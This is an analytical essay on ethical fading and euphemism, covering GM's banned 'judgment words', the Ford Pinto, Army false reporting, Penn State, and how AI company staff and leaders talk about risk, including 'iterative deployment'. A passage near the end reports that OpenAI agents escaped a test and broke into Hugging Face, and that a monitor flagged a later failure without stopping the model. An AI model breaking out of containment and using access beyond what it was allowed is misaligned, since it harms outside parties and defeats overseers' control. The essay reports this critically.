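If Valukas is right about the airbags, the label "customer convenience" mostly reflected a false belief, and the engineers would have made the same mistake whatever they called the problem. But losing power steering and power brakes in traffic is dangerous even with working airbags. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that in May 2004 GM's own committees had approved a recall of some Oldsmobile and GMC vehicles for stalling. Those vehicles differed in that they might not restart, but the recall suggests that people at GM could see a stall as a safety defect. Ignorance about the airbags is therefore only part of the explanation.

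The label probably did some harm of its own once people relied on it. In 2009 a predecessor of Mary Barra, who was GM's chief executive during the recall, saw a presentation that discussed the stalls only in connection with reducing warranty costs. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that this part of the presentation did not mention airbags, accidents or deaths. The executive was in much the same position as the director who reads "retention quality risk". But whoever prepared the slides may not have seen the danger either, in which case they had no moral concern to voice.

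The US regulator, NHTSA, didn't share GM's label but also missed the defect. The Department of Transportation acknowledged that NHTSA had reviewed data on Cobalt airbags in 2007 and 2010 and both times decided it could not justify a formal investigation. A congressional inquiry, summarised in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), blamed NHTSA for missed opportunities. NHTSA may have missed the defect partly because GM worded its reports to the regulator so carefully.

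### The words GM told staff to avoid

The clearest example of that language is a bulletin that GM sent to dealers and the regulator in December 2005. A draft said that the cars could "stall", but GM's product investigators removed the word, and the final version warned that a driver might "inadvertently turn off the ignition". CNNMoney reports that the quality manager who drafted the bulletin told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the cars. Others at GM confirmed that the word might attract the regulator's attention.

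People who remove a word for that reason know what readers might conclude from it, so this is not simple ethical fading. They may have sincerely thought the regulator would be wrong. Earlier that year, a GM spokesman had told a reporter that the stalls were not a safety concern, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

In January 2008, GM trained engineers to avoid "judgment words" in reports and presentations. The training slides, which NHTSA attached to its settlement with GM, list the words and suggest replacements for a few. Cutter Consortium's *Risks Made to Order* (2014) counts 69 words on the list. Some are lurid, such as "rolling sarcophagus", "Kevorkianesque" and "widow-maker", but others are ordinary engineering words, including "failure", "dangerous", "serious" and "safety related".

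| Instead of | GM suggested |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Bad | Below specification |
| Failed | A measurement, such as "broke and separated 10mm" |

Some of this was good advice. An engineer learns more from "broke and separated 10mm" than from "failed". The slides also praised an employee who reported that wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, because those timings help someone find the fault.

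The replacements for "safety" and "defect" are worse. "Has potential safety implications" expresses only a possibility, but the legal duty to notify the regulator depends on reaching a conclusion. "Does not perform to design" covers only parts that depart from their design, and a part can match its design and still be dangerous. The slides also listed "This is a safety and security issue" among comments that do not help solve problems.

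There is good evidence that GM wanted to limit its legal liability. In the slides, GM told staff to imagine their words in a major newspaper and showed them a DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial. According to Cutter Consortium, GM said it wanted factual, unemotional writing but conceded that some words had legal consequences.

GM had also seen a plainly worded memo used against it in court. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) describes the 1973 memo, in which a GM engineer estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. In 1981 a company lawyer wrote that the engineer's documents might be among the most damaging GM could ever have to produce. The memo became central to lawsuits over such fires, including a 1999 case in which a jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge later reduced.

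The list cannot have caused engineers to call the stalls a convenience problem in 2004 or 2005, because the training came later. It could have slowed the later investigation, especially if people were already afraid to write things down. In passages that Aerossurance quotes, several employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want notes taken. But it is difficult to connect any particular decision about the switch with a word on the list.

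GM paid the maximum penalty of $35 million for reporting the defect late, or about $16 for each recalled car. NHTSA (2014) criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers need. GM also agreed to disavow statements like those in the slides in its training, and this commitment lasts longer than the rest of the three-year settlement. In 2015 GM forfeited another $900 million to avoid prosecution.

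Jennings and Trautman call the delay an "elaborate cover-up", while Valukas describes a series of individual and organisational failures. Barra later testified that engineers misdiagnosed the stalls in 2004 and 2005, and that GM failed to disclose a deadly defect from about spring 2012 until February 2014. Ignorance could explain the first period much better than the second, so each account may be partly right about a different period.

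### Ford's recall coordinator

In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), Dennis Gioia describes what it felt like to miss the moral issue while working at another carmaker, Ford, in the early 1970s. Ford was then selling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. As a business student, Gioia had protested against the Vietnam War and criticised corporate conduct, and he joined Ford hoping to change it from within. By 1973 he was in charge of tracking incoming reports and making first recommendations about recalls.

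Gioia inherited about 100 active recall campaigns. To cope, he looked for faults that occurred often or had an obvious cause. The few reports of Pintos "lighting up", as a field representative put it, fitted neither description. Then he saw a burned-out Pinto at a company depot and was so revolted that he put the car forward for review. His colleagues wondered why he had brought it up, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall.

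The office reconsidered when it learned of crash tests that Ford had done before selling the car. The fuel tank had ruptured in eight of eleven vehicles, and the other three had all been modified to protect it. But the staff compared the Pinto with other small cars and found it only somewhat worse. Gioia again voted with the others against a recall. Ford recalled the car in 1978, three years after Gioia left.

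Before and after he worked at Ford, Gioia believed the company had a duty to recall a car like the Pinto. But he remembers "no strong *ethical* overtones to the case whatsoever" from his time there. He drove a Pinto at the time and later sold it to his sister, which suggests he was not hiding a fear about the car.

Gioia explains this by scripts, the mental routines people use to recognise a situation and decide how to act. His script for recalls did not include ethical considerations. At first he woke at night worrying that he had put somebody at risk, but he also learned to suppress emotion. Tenbrunsel and Messick trace ethical fading to self-deception, which serves a person's interests. Gioia's account requires only a heavy workload and a routine that usually works, so people could lose sight of a moral issue even when they have nothing to gain.

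Ford's legal office also barred staff from using the word "problem" publicly, even in service bulletins, because it suggested that Ford was admitting fault. They had to write "condition" instead, a word GM was still recommending 35 years later. But Gioia's first job title at Ford was "Problem Analyst", and he kept files of what he called safety problems. The rule seems to have protected Ford in public without changing how he thought, and he does not blame it for his votes.

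Plain words did not help much either. A Ford memo put the cost of protecting fuel tanks at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, which included 180 avoided deaths valued at $200,000 each. According to Gioia, Ford used this comparison to justify leaving the tank as it was, although the figures covered 12.5 million cars and trucks. The memo listed the deaths openly but treated them as one cost among others, so the way the decision was framed may have mattered more than the vocabulary.

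### False reports in the US Army

The US Army officially prizes honesty. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College talked with officers of different ranks about how they dealt with the Army's many requirements. An earlier study by Wong had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. They could not complete all of it but still had to report on whether they had.

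Officers bristled at the suggestion that they lied, but as the discussions went on, they described "hand-waving", "fudging", "massaging" figures and "checking the box". One admitted changing a report of a bomb blast to show that a soldier had been standing farther away, so that the soldier would not have to leave the unit for a brain injury check. Besides using euphemisms, officers often gave moral justifications, in Bandura's sense, for such reports, saying that a requirement was foolish or that they were protecting the mission or their troops.

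Wong and Gerras interpret this as ethical fading, citing Tenbrunsel and Messick's theory. Their evidence is unusually direct because the officers described their conduct while rejecting the plain name for it. But the evidence comes from conversations with researchers, so it doesn't show what officers thought as they signed a report or how many reports were false.

An officer given 41 more days of training than there is time for will leave something out, whatever the Army calls a false report, so the phrases did not create the problem. But they probably helped it last by making false reporting easier to live with and to teach to newcomers. They may have misled superiors less than one would expect. Wong and Gerras call the arrangement a "mutually agreed deception", and many senior officers had once filed such reports themselves.

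### How a report of abuse grew milder at Penn State

At Pennsylvania State University, a plain report seems to have become vaguer as people passed it on. *Euphemisms and Ethics* (2014), by Kristen Lucas and Jeremy Fyke, traces its wording through court documents and the report of an investigation the university commissioned.

In February 2001 Mike McQueary, a junior member of the football staff, saw the former assistant coach Jerry Sandusky with a boy in the showers. McQueary later testified that he believed he was witnessing a sexual assault. The people who then heard about it gave the following accounts in later testimony or to investigators.

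| Who heard of it | How they described it |
|---|---|
| Joe Paterno, head coach | "Fondling" or something "of a sexual nature" |
| Tim Curley, athletic director | "Horsing around" |
| Graham Spanier, university president | "Horsing around" |

McQueary said that he had spared Paterno the explicit details out of respect. He was the only witness, so when he softened his account, he affected what everybody above him knew, since they depended at least partly on what he chose to say. "Horsing around" also suggests a different response, because someone who hears of horseplay may think a quiet word is enough, whereas a sexual assault on a child is an obvious reason to call the police.

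The leaders' emails support this reading. They had planned to inform the child welfare authorities, but Curley then proposed speaking to Sandusky first, offering him "professional help" and going to the authorities only if he did not cooperate. Curley called the matter "the situation". Spanier agreed to the plan and called it "humane". No one reported Sandusky to the authorities at that time, and he went on to abuse other boys. In 2012 a jury convicted him of 45 counts of abuse.

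Lucas and Fyke argue that the euphemisms shaped how the leaders understood the incident and made it easier to overlook its moral side. Their case is the closest documented example of one speaker's mild wording influencing the next person's decision, and it fits the hypothesis that one person's moral muteness can cause ethical fading in others.

But the leaders had other sources. McQueary met Curley and Gary Schultz, a university vice-president, about ten days after the incident, and testified that he told them it was sexual. Schultz had already asked a lawyer about reporting suspected child abuse, so at least one of them had the plain name in mind. When Spanier approved the milder plan by email, he also wrote that the university could become "vulnerable for not having reported it".

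The phrase "horsing around" may date from after 2001. Much of the evidence about what people said that year comes from testimony a decade later, when some of them faced criminal charges and had a strong reason to remember a mild report. The emails are better evidence because they were written at the time, but the people who used vague language in them had already heard the news. The emails can't show whether vagueness led to the decision or made people more comfortable with one they wanted to make.

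### Hindsight and the cases nobody studies

Readers of these cases already know how they ended, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. Gioia received the photographs of a burned Pinto among hundreds of reports about other faults, most of which never became famous, and he had to work out which cases deserved attention. The photographs now look like an unmistakable warning. Some of his students, who know from the start that the case is about the Pinto, are angry when they learn how he voted.

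Hindsight also makes ordinary words look suspicious. "Condition" seems sinister in a file about a fatal defect but unremarkable in one about a sticking door. Hindsight can distort memory too. Gioia was convinced for several years that he had voted correctly, then changed his mind, and he admits that his reflections may be "personal revisionist history".

Studying only failures can also make a common practice look like a cause of failure. Suppose 100 manufacturers train staff to write "condition" and five of them have a scandal. Researchers who study only those five will find the training every time and may conclude that it caused the scandals. But if five of another 100 manufacturers that let staff write "problem" also have a scandal, the training made no difference. Researchers need to know about all 200 to tell, but few long reports cover companies that recalled their cars on time.

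GM's 2008 slides include two cases in which a problem was given a mild name and repaired anyway. Under the heading "Condition", they describe headliner trim that might not absorb enough energy in a crash. GM arranged to add material to 67,000 cars of two models, at an estimated cost of $2 million, and to 122,000 Cobalt coupes for $8.9 million. In both cases the trim might have failed a federal safety standard, so nobody had to decide whether to call it a safety matter. With the ignition switch, GM's staff had to make that judgement themselves, so a mild name could do more harm.

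## What people inside AI companies report

The people Valukas and the other investigators interviewed had something to defend, because a failure had already happened. Researchers have interviewed staff at AI companies in the ordinary course of their work, much as Bird and Waters did with managers. These interviews are a better guide to everyday talk than the public statements of people who resign, because the researchers sought out participants instead of hearing only from those with a grievance.

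### How ethics staff argue with product teams

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight unnamed technology companies. The participants measured harms from AI products, advised colleagues on how to reduce those harms, or tested systems by trying to make them misbehave. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly sell to other businesses. The researchers did not seek out legal or policy staff.

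Ethics staff could measure a problem but had little formal power to make anyone fix it, because product teams owned their products. An applied scientist who joined one major launch three months before release recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Another participant's team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to compare versions of a product, then found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. In earlier interviews, Ali and colleagues had found a similar gap between companies' ethical principles and their products. They call ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because such staff try to change the organisation from within.

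Ethics staff also had to compete with product managers' forecasts. One participant pointed out that a product manager can promise a feature will contribute 20% to the team's main target by the end of the quarter, while a warning about a possible harm is less concrete. The harm that a successful fix prevents is also hard to count. Participants responded by translating their concerns in three ways.

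| Translation | What staff told product teams | Why it helped | What fell outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A current or coming law requires this | Lawyers could overrule executives | Harms that no law covers |
| Product quality | The product will work better and keep its users | It served goals the team already had | Harms to small groups of users |
| Crisis response | The harm is already serious or public | The company wanted a quick repair | Problems that had not yet caused a crisis |

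Regulation worked best. Thirteen participants described setting priorities by legal risk, and one said that a single lawyer calling something a requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". In Mayer and colleagues' surveys of other workplaces, by contrast, business language made little difference to whether managers supported a social issue. The two findings are compatible because a legal requirement takes the decision away from the product manager, who no longer has to be persuaded that the harm matters.

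Crises temporarily gave ethics staff more freedom. An engineer who worked on information reliability said product teams cooperated more readily during elections and public unrest. One fix from such a period grew into a lasting project on sensitive content. But companies in a hurry also chose fixes that hid a problem without removing its cause. For example, one company imposed a list of blocked words before a public demonstration, which broke other systems.

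### Staff who hid the moral question and staff who saw no conflict

Some participants told Ahlawat and colleagues that they deliberately built a business case to win over product teams. They practiced a form of moral muteness by translating questions about what is right into those teams' language and measurements, to obscure the questions so that nobody would contest them.

The ethics staff wanted to avoid an argument that they expected to lose or that might never end, whereas the managers Bird and Waters studied worried about harmony and about looking weak. A team can agree that a feature is faulty without agreeing on what fairness demands, which helps someone with three months before a launch. The disagreement will return if the fairer version turns out to be less popular.

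Other participants sincerely equated ethics with quality. They took ethical AI to mean a consistent experience for each user, or a system that does what its makers intend. Several product managers thought companies that neglected ethics would be unable to release usable models. The paper attributes the deliberate strategy to five participants and the sincere view to eight, with no overlap. These counts are too small to show much about how common each attitude is. But since both exist, two people in the same meeting can make the same argument when only one of them is hiding a moral reason.

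Sincerely seeing fairness as a matter of quality could be ethical fading, but it need not be. If a speech system fails more often for people with a certain accent, it is both inaccurate and unfair, and an engineer who fixes it as an inaccuracy has not overlooked anything important. The view causes trouble only when quality and fairness require different things, as in two of the participants' examples. In one, a company blocked or altered outputs that contained certain identity terms, which lowered its own risk but also erased the people those terms describe. In the other, executives wanted to cut civic and political content across a platform to make it more entertaining, until an information integrity team pointed out that some of that content had public value.

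Someone who asked only whether users were satisfied might have missed both problems. But the participant who raised the first problem was one of the eight who equated ethics with quality, so for at least that person, thinking in terms of quality did not prevent moral awareness.

Many participants also believed that they should supply analysis and product managers should decide. One was frustrated by product teams that compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought that "this is the right way for it to be done", because a model also has to be useful and affordable. The British fruit buyer in Molthan-Hill's study took a similar view of staying neutral. This division of labour is defensible, but the person who decides may see only a measurement passed on by the person who saw the harm.

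This is how one person's muteness could lead to another's fading. Ahlawat and colleagues could not observe whether it did, because they interviewed ethics staff and not the product leaders they spoke to. Participants said many of those leaders considered AI harms hypothetical. That might be fading, an honest estimate that the harms were unlikely, or a convenient thing to say to a colleague who wants to delay a launch.

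Some evidence also counts against fading. Participants at different companies said that people inside the company already knew about certain faults in generative AI products that made news after release, but nobody had given those faults priority. Whoever set the priorities may not have heard about the faults, but others at the companies had noticed them.

### Concerns that fitted none of the translations

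A product manager who worked on fairness said that if an issue carried no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Another participant wanted to promote local material about civic life, but the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its main targets.

Legal arguments had drawbacks even when they succeeded. Three participants said their teams had shifted towards compliance, which left too little time for work on explaining AI decisions to users or giving users more control. One of them thought the team now did the right thing for the company and the regulators but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

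So translation affected which concerns staff raised, as well as how they described them. Staff learned which reasons product teams accepted, then looked for issues they could justify with those reasons. Ahlawat and colleagues found that participants trimmed their requests in advance because they expected a refusal. Concerns dropped this way never appear in a meeting or a document. An auditor who compared the ethics team's requests with the product team's decisions might therefore find that the company agreed to most requests, and could easily conclude that it took ethics seriously.

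Moral muteness can lead employees to drop a concern, which is silence in the narrow sense. An employee who has spent two years presenting moral concerns as quality problems has no established way to raise one that isn't a quality problem.

Ahlawat and colleagues draw two comparisons with related professions, which suggest different conclusions. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that privacy staff at technology companies were so constrained that they ended up serving the surveillance they had hoped to limit. He adds that vague privacy laws let companies define compliance for themselves, and that courts then come to accept a company's procedures as proof that it obeys the law. If AI law develops in the same way, "the law requires it" could mean little more than "our own process requires it", and the best of the three translations would lose its force.

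The more hopeful comparison is with designers who care about ethics and present it as good business, for example by describing neglected users as an untapped market. Richmond Wong calls this "soft resistance", which colleagues find radical even though outsiders find it feeble. Some participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had achieved lasting changes this way. At the better-organised companies, products had to pass several reviews before release, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its best results.

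This evidence all dates from 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when participants described product teams racing to add generative AI. Staff who work on catastrophic risk today may have more authority than these participants had, and the systems they worry about can do far more. But people who cannot give orders probably still have an incentive to use reasons that those in charge already accept.

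### How people who build AI agents reason about harm

*From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, December 2025) reports interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Each participant was asked ten questions about three invented cases involving agents in manufacturing companies. In one case, an agent that schedules workers' shifts begins to affect some groups worse than others, and workers allege discrimination. The interviewers asked what should happen and why.

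Roberts and Zarrin expected answers based on values such as fairness, privacy and safety. Most participants rarely gave such answers and instead reasoned from law, company policy or business practice. The researchers sorted the answers into three kinds.

| Kind of reasoning | What the participant emphasised | What one participant said |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-centric | Legality, business results and the customer's right to decide | "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" |
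| Design-centric | Technical safeguards and human review | "it needs to be a human being that makes the final decision" |
| Ethics-centric | Moral duties beyond law and policy | "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong" |

Muteness does not easily explain this result, because Bird and Waters' managers and Sonenshein's students readily gave researchers their moral reasons. Roberts and Zarrin's participants had no boss to persuade and were asked about ethical dilemmas, yet most of them still spoke of customers and rules. They seem instead to have adopted a business or technical decision frame. That would fit ethical fading, though some of them may never have thought of such cases as moral.

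The software engineer who mentioned OneNote, a note-taking program, had plainly thought about responsibility and assigned it to the user. Bandura might call this shifting the blame, but it is also an ordinary moral position, which most people hold about the makers of pens and telephones. The comparison is weak because a note-taking program does nothing until someone types, whereas an AI agent chooses many of its own steps. An engineer who sees the two as alike may underestimate how much of the outcome depends on the design.

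People who reason about design can also prevent harm without mentioning morality. An engineer who insists that a person review every shift schedule protects the workers, whatever the engineer's reason. The reverse of muteness is possible too, since people can use moral words without having moral reasons. One product manager usually argued from customers' interests and made an ethical argument on only one question, where it happened to serve the company in the long run.

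The study is small, and its categories are loose. It quotes one engineering manager as an example of design-centric reasoning, then describes the same person as consistently customer-focused. The invented cases about business customers may also have led participants to talk about contracts and policy. They could respond quite differently to a decision about their own product with a deadline approaching.

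Roberts and Zarrin built on a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues that compared AI practitioners with the US public and with online workers who label training data. The practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important overall than the other two groups did. They were also more likely to put fairness, inclusiveness and dignity first, while the other groups emphasised safety, privacy and performance. Staff can therefore have firm moral views and still give some risks less attention than the public would. At least in 2022, a lack of talk about safety may partly have reflected what practitioners cared about most.

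### What people say when they leave

Several well-known accounts of AI companies come from people who resigned in protest. In May 2024 Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led research on safeguards. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his resignation letter, which mentions "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but gives no specific reason for leaving.

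Both statements are moral, and neither writer had lost sight of the issue, but readers can learn more from Leike's. He named a choice between safety and products, which OpenAI could dispute. Sharma's sentence could describe a dangerous launch, an office quarrel or the general difficulty of living up to one's ideals, which shows that plain moral words can be as uninformative as the phrase "retention quality risk".

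Such accounts cannot show how common muteness is, because people who publish their reasons for quitting are, almost by definition, not mute. Colleagues who share the concern but put it in product terms mostly stay, as do those who see no problem. Some commentators also suspect self-interest. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how, after one resignation, people online demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Wealth may explain why someone can afford to speak out at a certain moment, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

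Former staff also write favourable accounts. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former employee, describes a company where good ideas can come from anyone and where there was no plan for the next quarter when the writer arrived. This suggests that researchers had considerable freedom to raise ideas. It also fits critics' complaint that such companies work out their direction as they go.

The most detailed recent criticism is David Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", from October 2026. Robinson has probably read more of what OpenAI wrote about the risks of its products than almost anyone. He spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the rules for severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial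 and error is over’* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He did not accuse them of hiding their worries, but he complained that the company sprints from one launch to the next and cannot take enough care. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a rather sensational Chinese summary, adds that staff seldom had a chance to consider major changes. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone who had practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down.

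This resembles Gioia's account of workload and routine at Ford more than moral muteness. Robinson also blames optimism. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he criticised the assumption that a company can sort out problems as they appear. According to Сизов's *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (2026), he considered this assumption typical of Silicon Valley. People who assume this can know about a risk and discuss it freely, but they treat it as a problem to fix later when it might be a reason not to go ahead.

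The essay is one person's judgement. Less than a month earlier, according to 华尔街见闻, Robinson had advertised for an editor to work on safety transparency at OpenAI. He may have changed his mind quickly, or thought the work was worth doing even at a company he was about to leave.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since expressed a view partly consistent with his. Brockman told an audience in November 2026 that models had become so capable that the company had to think about safety, security and alignment, and he called this a huge cultural shift for the whole industry. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) reports the remark and says he also described the situation as new. That description is odd because OpenAI's stated mission has concerned safe AI for years. Brockman may have meant that safety had become urgent for everyone, including people who build products, after long being left to specialists.

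### Is "iterative deployment" a euphemism?

In his essay, Robinson disputes OpenAI's name for its approach. "OpenAI has thrived by trial and error (which it calls 'iterative deployment')," he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). He added that the approach guarantees periodic failures "by its very nature", and that these grow as systems become more capable. If he is right about the name, OpenAI is using a mild term for a practice that would sound reckless if described plainly.

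*How we think about safety and alignment* gives OpenAI's reasons for releasing its systems gradually. It first describes two ways AI might develop. If AI were to leap from toy systems to world-changing ones, developers could rehearse for that moment only by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. In that case, a company can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

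Experience provides some support for this. In 2022, two years after it first let outside developers use its models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Even extensive laboratory testing might not have revealed them. OpenAI also wrote in the same summary that basic safety research has "significant benefits for the commercial utility of AI systems". Ethics staff elsewhere were making the same product-quality argument to their managers.

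The argument depends on the unstated assumption that each failure is small enough to recover from. As an invented example, if lessons from earlier releases cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5% per launch, but more capable systems make such a failure ten times as harmful, the expected harm per launch rises fivefold. At 5% per launch, the chance of at least one serious failure in 12 launches is about 46%. OpenAI and Robinson could therefore both be right, OpenAI that it learns from deployment and Robinson that the danger is increasing.

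Robinson supports his case with events from 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the essay, the monitoring system raised an alarm in the later case but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

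OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, Constantin reports. A spokesperson also told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Express Tribune. OpenAI had done so that same week, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests. In its reply, OpenAI did not address Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants, where several layers of protection stand between one mistake and a disaster. The company's own statement of principles also cites nuclear power and aerospace as models for its layers of defence. OpenAI and Robinson disagree about whether those layers exist and work.

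The term does not seem to be a euphemism. OpenAI can explain it plainly, and its explanation matches Robinson's in the main points: the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Neither explanation would mislead a reader about the policy. Robinson rejects the policy itself, and he would presumably still reject it if OpenAI called it trial and error.

The two names suggest different things. "Iterative" is a familiar term in software development, where a team can usually replace a bad version within days with little loss. "Trial and error" refers to the errors but not to the tests that OpenAI runs before a release. Neither name is neutral, just as "Wall Street" and "Community" were not neutral names for a game. The practice also exists elsewhere under other names. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants described a "release and review" approach at their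 companies, and one supported marketing a new product as experimental because users would then expect faults and the company could release it more easily.

The case for calling "iterative deployment" a euphemism is stronger when the term is stretched to cover accidents. At a conference in November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the break-ins by its agents as lessons in a learning process. He then said that OpenAI follows a strategy of iterative deployment and that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test, and OpenAI had not deployed them in the usual sense. A company chooses to run a monitored release to users as an experiment, whereas this break-in was an accident at another company, and the victims never agreed to take part. Describing both as iterative deployment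 makes the accident seem part of the plan. Altman may have meant only that OpenAI learns from its mistakes, and the Chinese report condenses an American one.

People also disagree about what "iterative deployment" excludes. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was involved in the release of GPT-2, objected to the company's account of that release, arguing that the caution was justified at the time. He said it was also entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned. OpenAI's principles likewise allow for releasing a future system only to trusted users, or keeping it in a controlled setting. Because the term covers a full release, a partial one and a decision to withhold, it gives staff little help in choosing between them, and they would have to ask what evidence would justify each.

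Sam Altman has spoken bluntly about harm from AI. In October 2026 he said that the world must accept some "bad things" from AI in return for its benefits, though not catastrophic risks, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) lists scams, hacks and other misuse among them. *Sam Altman专访* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese digest of an interview with him, reports a further moral reason, which is that he considers it unacceptable for a single San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits.

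Altman acknowledges the harm and says that a greater good outweighs it, which someone suffering from ethical fading or relying on euphemism would not do. Critics could call this moral justification in Bandura's sense, while supporters could call it an ordinary judgement about harms and benefits, like those governments make about cars. Plainer language will not settle who should bear the harms, or whether a company can reliably tell a tolerable failure from the start of a catastrophic one. Robinson's argument applies mainly to the second question.

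### Muteness and enforced silence

Staff at AI companies may also say little about risk because someone has forbidden it or because they fear losing their jobs. An outsider can easily mistake this silence for moral muteness. Who doesn't hear the concern depends on the cause.

| What holds the speaker back | Who misses what |
|---|---|
| Belief that only business reasons work | Colleagues hear the concern without its moral part |
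| Expectation of a refusal | Nobody hears the concern |
| Confidentiality terms | People outside the company do not hear it, though colleagues may |
| Fear of dismissal | Managers may not hear it, though trusted colleagues may |

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. For many, that equity was most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He shared details with the journalist Kelsey Piper of *Vox*, and OpenAI dropped the requirement after the terms became public.

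Such an agreement restricts what people say to outsiders after they leave, so it cannot explain how an employee describes a harm in an internal meeting. It does distort the public record, because former employees had a strong financial reason to say nothing or to be vague. The small number of complaints from those years is therefore poor evidence that staff were content. Researchers who compare public criticism before and after May 2024 could mistake the end of a legal threat for a change in how people felt.

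Fear of losing one's job is harder to separate from muteness, because it can produce both silence and business language. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants lost their jobs before or after the interviews, and one said that an ethics team's work "really can be wiped out overnight". A team in that position has to prove its worth to executives, and the simplest way is to show that its work improves the product, which means describing ethics as quality. The same insecurity may stop staff from raising a concern that would cost the company money and bring it no benefit.

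In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to 凤凰网, the company said they had handled sensitive information improperly and outside its established procedures, and had damaged the trust its work requires. By the company's account, the case is about confidentiality, and it doesn't show how the researchers described risk.

Whether or not the company was right to dismiss the safety researchers, employees who know only that the researchers lost their jobs over sensitive information may write less down or say less about risk.

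Altman supports outside testing but says that people must keep to confidentiality agreements, 虎嗅网 reports. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July 2026, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret they like. But he argued that the kind of information the three were accused of mishandling matters a great deal, 凤凰网 reports. If it was a method for training models, other staff can keep discussing risk as before. If it was evidence about how a model behaves or how well the company monitors it, the rule covers the facts people need to raise a concern. A cautious employee who is unsure what the rule covers then has good reason to keep to product language or say nothing.

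## What AI companies' own documents say

Outsiders have little to study when staff keep quiet about risk, but the staff's employers publish a great deal about it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish safety policies, research summaries, opinion pieces and accounts of what went wrong. Anyone can count the words in these texts and compare their wording from year to year.

### Seventy-five documents about safety

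In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies behind three widely used chatbots, write about safety. They chose the companies by market share and left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. They searched each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. Their final set of 75 documents, collected by July 2025, contained 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

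The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language creates and maintains power. They labelled passages by topic, such as the developer's responsibility, and by technique, such as metaphor. Two researchers refined the labels by labelling samples independently, and one then labelled the whole set. Finally, they compared passages to see what the companies left out and whom the companies presented as in charge.

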